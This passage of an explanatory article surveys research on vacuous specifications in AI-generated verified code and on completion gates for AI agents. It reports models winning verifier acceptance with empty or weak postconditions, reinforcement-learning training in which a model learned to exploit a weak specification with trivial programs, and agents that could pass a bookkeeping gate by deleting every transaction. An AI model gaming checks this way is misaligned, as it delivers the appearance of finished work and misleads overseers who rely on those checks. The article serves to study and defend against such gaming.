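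The rate of empty postconditions varied greatly between systems. With the same model, GPT-4o, AutoVerus got 77.0% of its programs accepted and StarVerus got 73.4%. AutoVerus would rank higher by acceptance alone, but it more often proved nothing, because the postcondition was empty in 12.6% of its results that Wang and colleagues could score, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus.

Many more specifications were incomplete but not empty. In one example, a function was supposed to return a shortest list from a given collection. The specification required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection, so it allowed the answer [9] for the lists [1, 2] and [3].

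Wang and colleagues added two further checks to find such gaps. One runs the specification on sample inputs and outputs, some deliberately wrong, and the other compares it logically with a reference specification. Only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed all three checks. The rest were not necessarily faulty, because 55% of the programs that failed a check did so only because the verifier could not prove that the two specifications agreed. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 61 suspicious reference specifications and found likely defects in 36. The models they tested include GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, so newer models may do better.

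A newer model does not help if its instructions don't ask for a postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 with a published method for generating verified Python programs through Dafny. They counted how many accepted programs had any postcondition, and how many had one that referred to a definition in a separate specification file.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs tied to the specification file |
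|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, almost 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The likely reason is that the worked example in the prompt has none and instead lists expected results. Dafny assumes these results during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues did not test other prompts, so they cannot rule out other causes.

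Most of the programs were nevertheless correct. On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. The 99.1% acceptance rate added almost no evidence that the programs worked.

The last column of the table is a rough measure because it excludes programs with a meaningful postcondition written directly in the code and includes programs that refer to an empty definition. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that delivers a program as verified only if it passes this test. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the system's fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. On the second set, it produced a fully verified program in only 22% of attempts.

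### When training rewards acceptance

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) found that rewarding a model whenever the verifier accepts its program can teach it to exploit weak specifications. In one task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result not be negative. The model began writing short, repetitive programs that earned the full reward without implementing the intended algorithm. The idle runway controller arose in the same way, from a search that found the simplest solution the specification allowed.

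The incentive is stronger if the model also writes the specification. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that a passing empty specification can earn more reward than a serious attempt that fails, so training may converge on empty specifications. *SpecRL* therefore gives no reward for "ensures true" or "requires false". A rule against those two phrases would not catch "m ≥ 0", and *SpecRL* also uses tests to reward specifications for completeness.

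In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the model receives the specification at the start and must return it unchanged. The training program detects any clause that the model has added, dropped, weakened or strengthened. The proof shows only that the code meets the specification the model received, so it does not rule out errors in the specification itself.

Those specifications need checking too. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (*A benchmark for vericoding*, 2025) collected 12,504 specifications and used language models to translate many of them between verification languages. They had another model look for translations that replaced a demanding postcondition with "ensures true". When they inspected a random sample by hand, they still found a few that allowed trivial solutions. Some of these faults came from the translation, and others were already in human-written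 specifications. *ExVerus* (2026) found so many always-true conditions in another translated collection that it asked a language model to judge each task five times and took a majority vote, after which only 67 tasks remained.

Models released in 2026 make subtler mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task in which two numbers must have no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a condition that rules out only pairs where both numbers are even, so it accepts 3 and 6. In another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that rejects correct solutions. Tests that check only for weak specifications would miss this error.

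Hardware engineers have an advantage here because they can use the vacuity detection developed for model checking. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write security properties for computer chips and discards those that hold vacuously. The paper compares this tool with eleven earlier ones based on language models, none of which included a vacuity check.

### Completion checks that pass on an empty file

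Most work that agents do has no formal specification, and agent software often treats a step as finished when the agent reports that it is. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes that a separate program, called a gate, check the result instead. If the gate rejects it, the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The agent cannot change the gate, and its own claim to have finished has no effect.

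A separate gate can still pass when there is nothing to check. In one task, the agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. Both conditions hold for accounts with no transactions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The agent's instructions prohibited this, but the gate did not check for it.

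Bhardwaj and colleagues call a gate *vacuous* if its condition holds when the files it should check are absent or empty. An agent can pass any such gate in one attempt by deleting its work. This definition is narrower than vacuous satisfaction in general, but it is easy to test.

They applied it to their own catalogue of 69 tasks, which covers areas such as law, finance, medicine and software. For 57 of the tasks, a program took a correct result, damaged it without any information about the gate, and recorded whether the gate noticed. For ten tasks, including some of the others, five AI agents also wrote subtler faulty versions after reading only the task's stated purpose. The tests found 47 defects in gates that had passed review and were already in use:

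- In 34 cases, a gate accepted faulty work, including 14 where it still did so after a partial repair.
- In 11 cases, a gate reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work.
- In two cases, a gate rejected correct work.

The paper describes all 47 defects as vacuity, but rejecting correct work is a different fault. The total is also a count of defects rather than tasks, so it doesn't mean that 47 of the 69 gates were vacuous.

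After repairing the gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues reran the same tests and found no errors. This was weak evidence because they had used those tests to guide the repairs. They therefore left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of damage that kept a file's structure but removed its content.

| Test of the repaired gates | Faulty versions wrongly accepted | Correct versions wrongly rejected |
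|---|---|---|
| Same tests as before the repairs | 0 of 209 | 0 of 62 |
| New kind of damage | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 0 of 35 |

With only 60 faulty versions, the true rate for this kind of damage could plausibly be from 14% to 35%. One of the 14 versions was a data-protection agreement with all the required headings but no text beneath them. An earlier repair to a similar gate had added a check for text under each heading, but nobody had applied it to this one.

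The 23.3% measures how these gates respond to deliberate damage, not how often they pass agents' unfinished work, because real agents may make different mistakes. The same team wrote the tasks, the gates and the damaging program, so all three could omit a fault that the team did not think of. The team did not test any other agent software. A later audit by two AI agents found a kind of error that the method cannot produce, in which the thing under test supplies the value used to judge it.

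At first, the measuring program could read only one kind of gate and left out 24 tasks that used other kinds, without reporting the omission. Later, it gave no verdict on 84 of 233 altered files and excluded them from the calculation, so its perfect score covered only the rest. The nuclear regulator guards against a similar mistake by reporting "N/A" for reactors with too few operating hours.

The basic remedy is to require that the work exists before checking its quality. For the accounts, the gate now also checks that every original transaction is still there, so an agent can't pass by deleting any. Like a traffic floor, such a minimum can be set too high, and the gate would then reject legitimate work.

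A developer might also want a language model to judge qualities that a simple program can't measure. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow this only if the work must also pass the original gate. The model then cannot increase the number of faulty results accepted, however unreliable it is, but it can reject correct ones. Each wrong rejection uses up an attempt, and if the attempts run out, the system stops without delivering anything.
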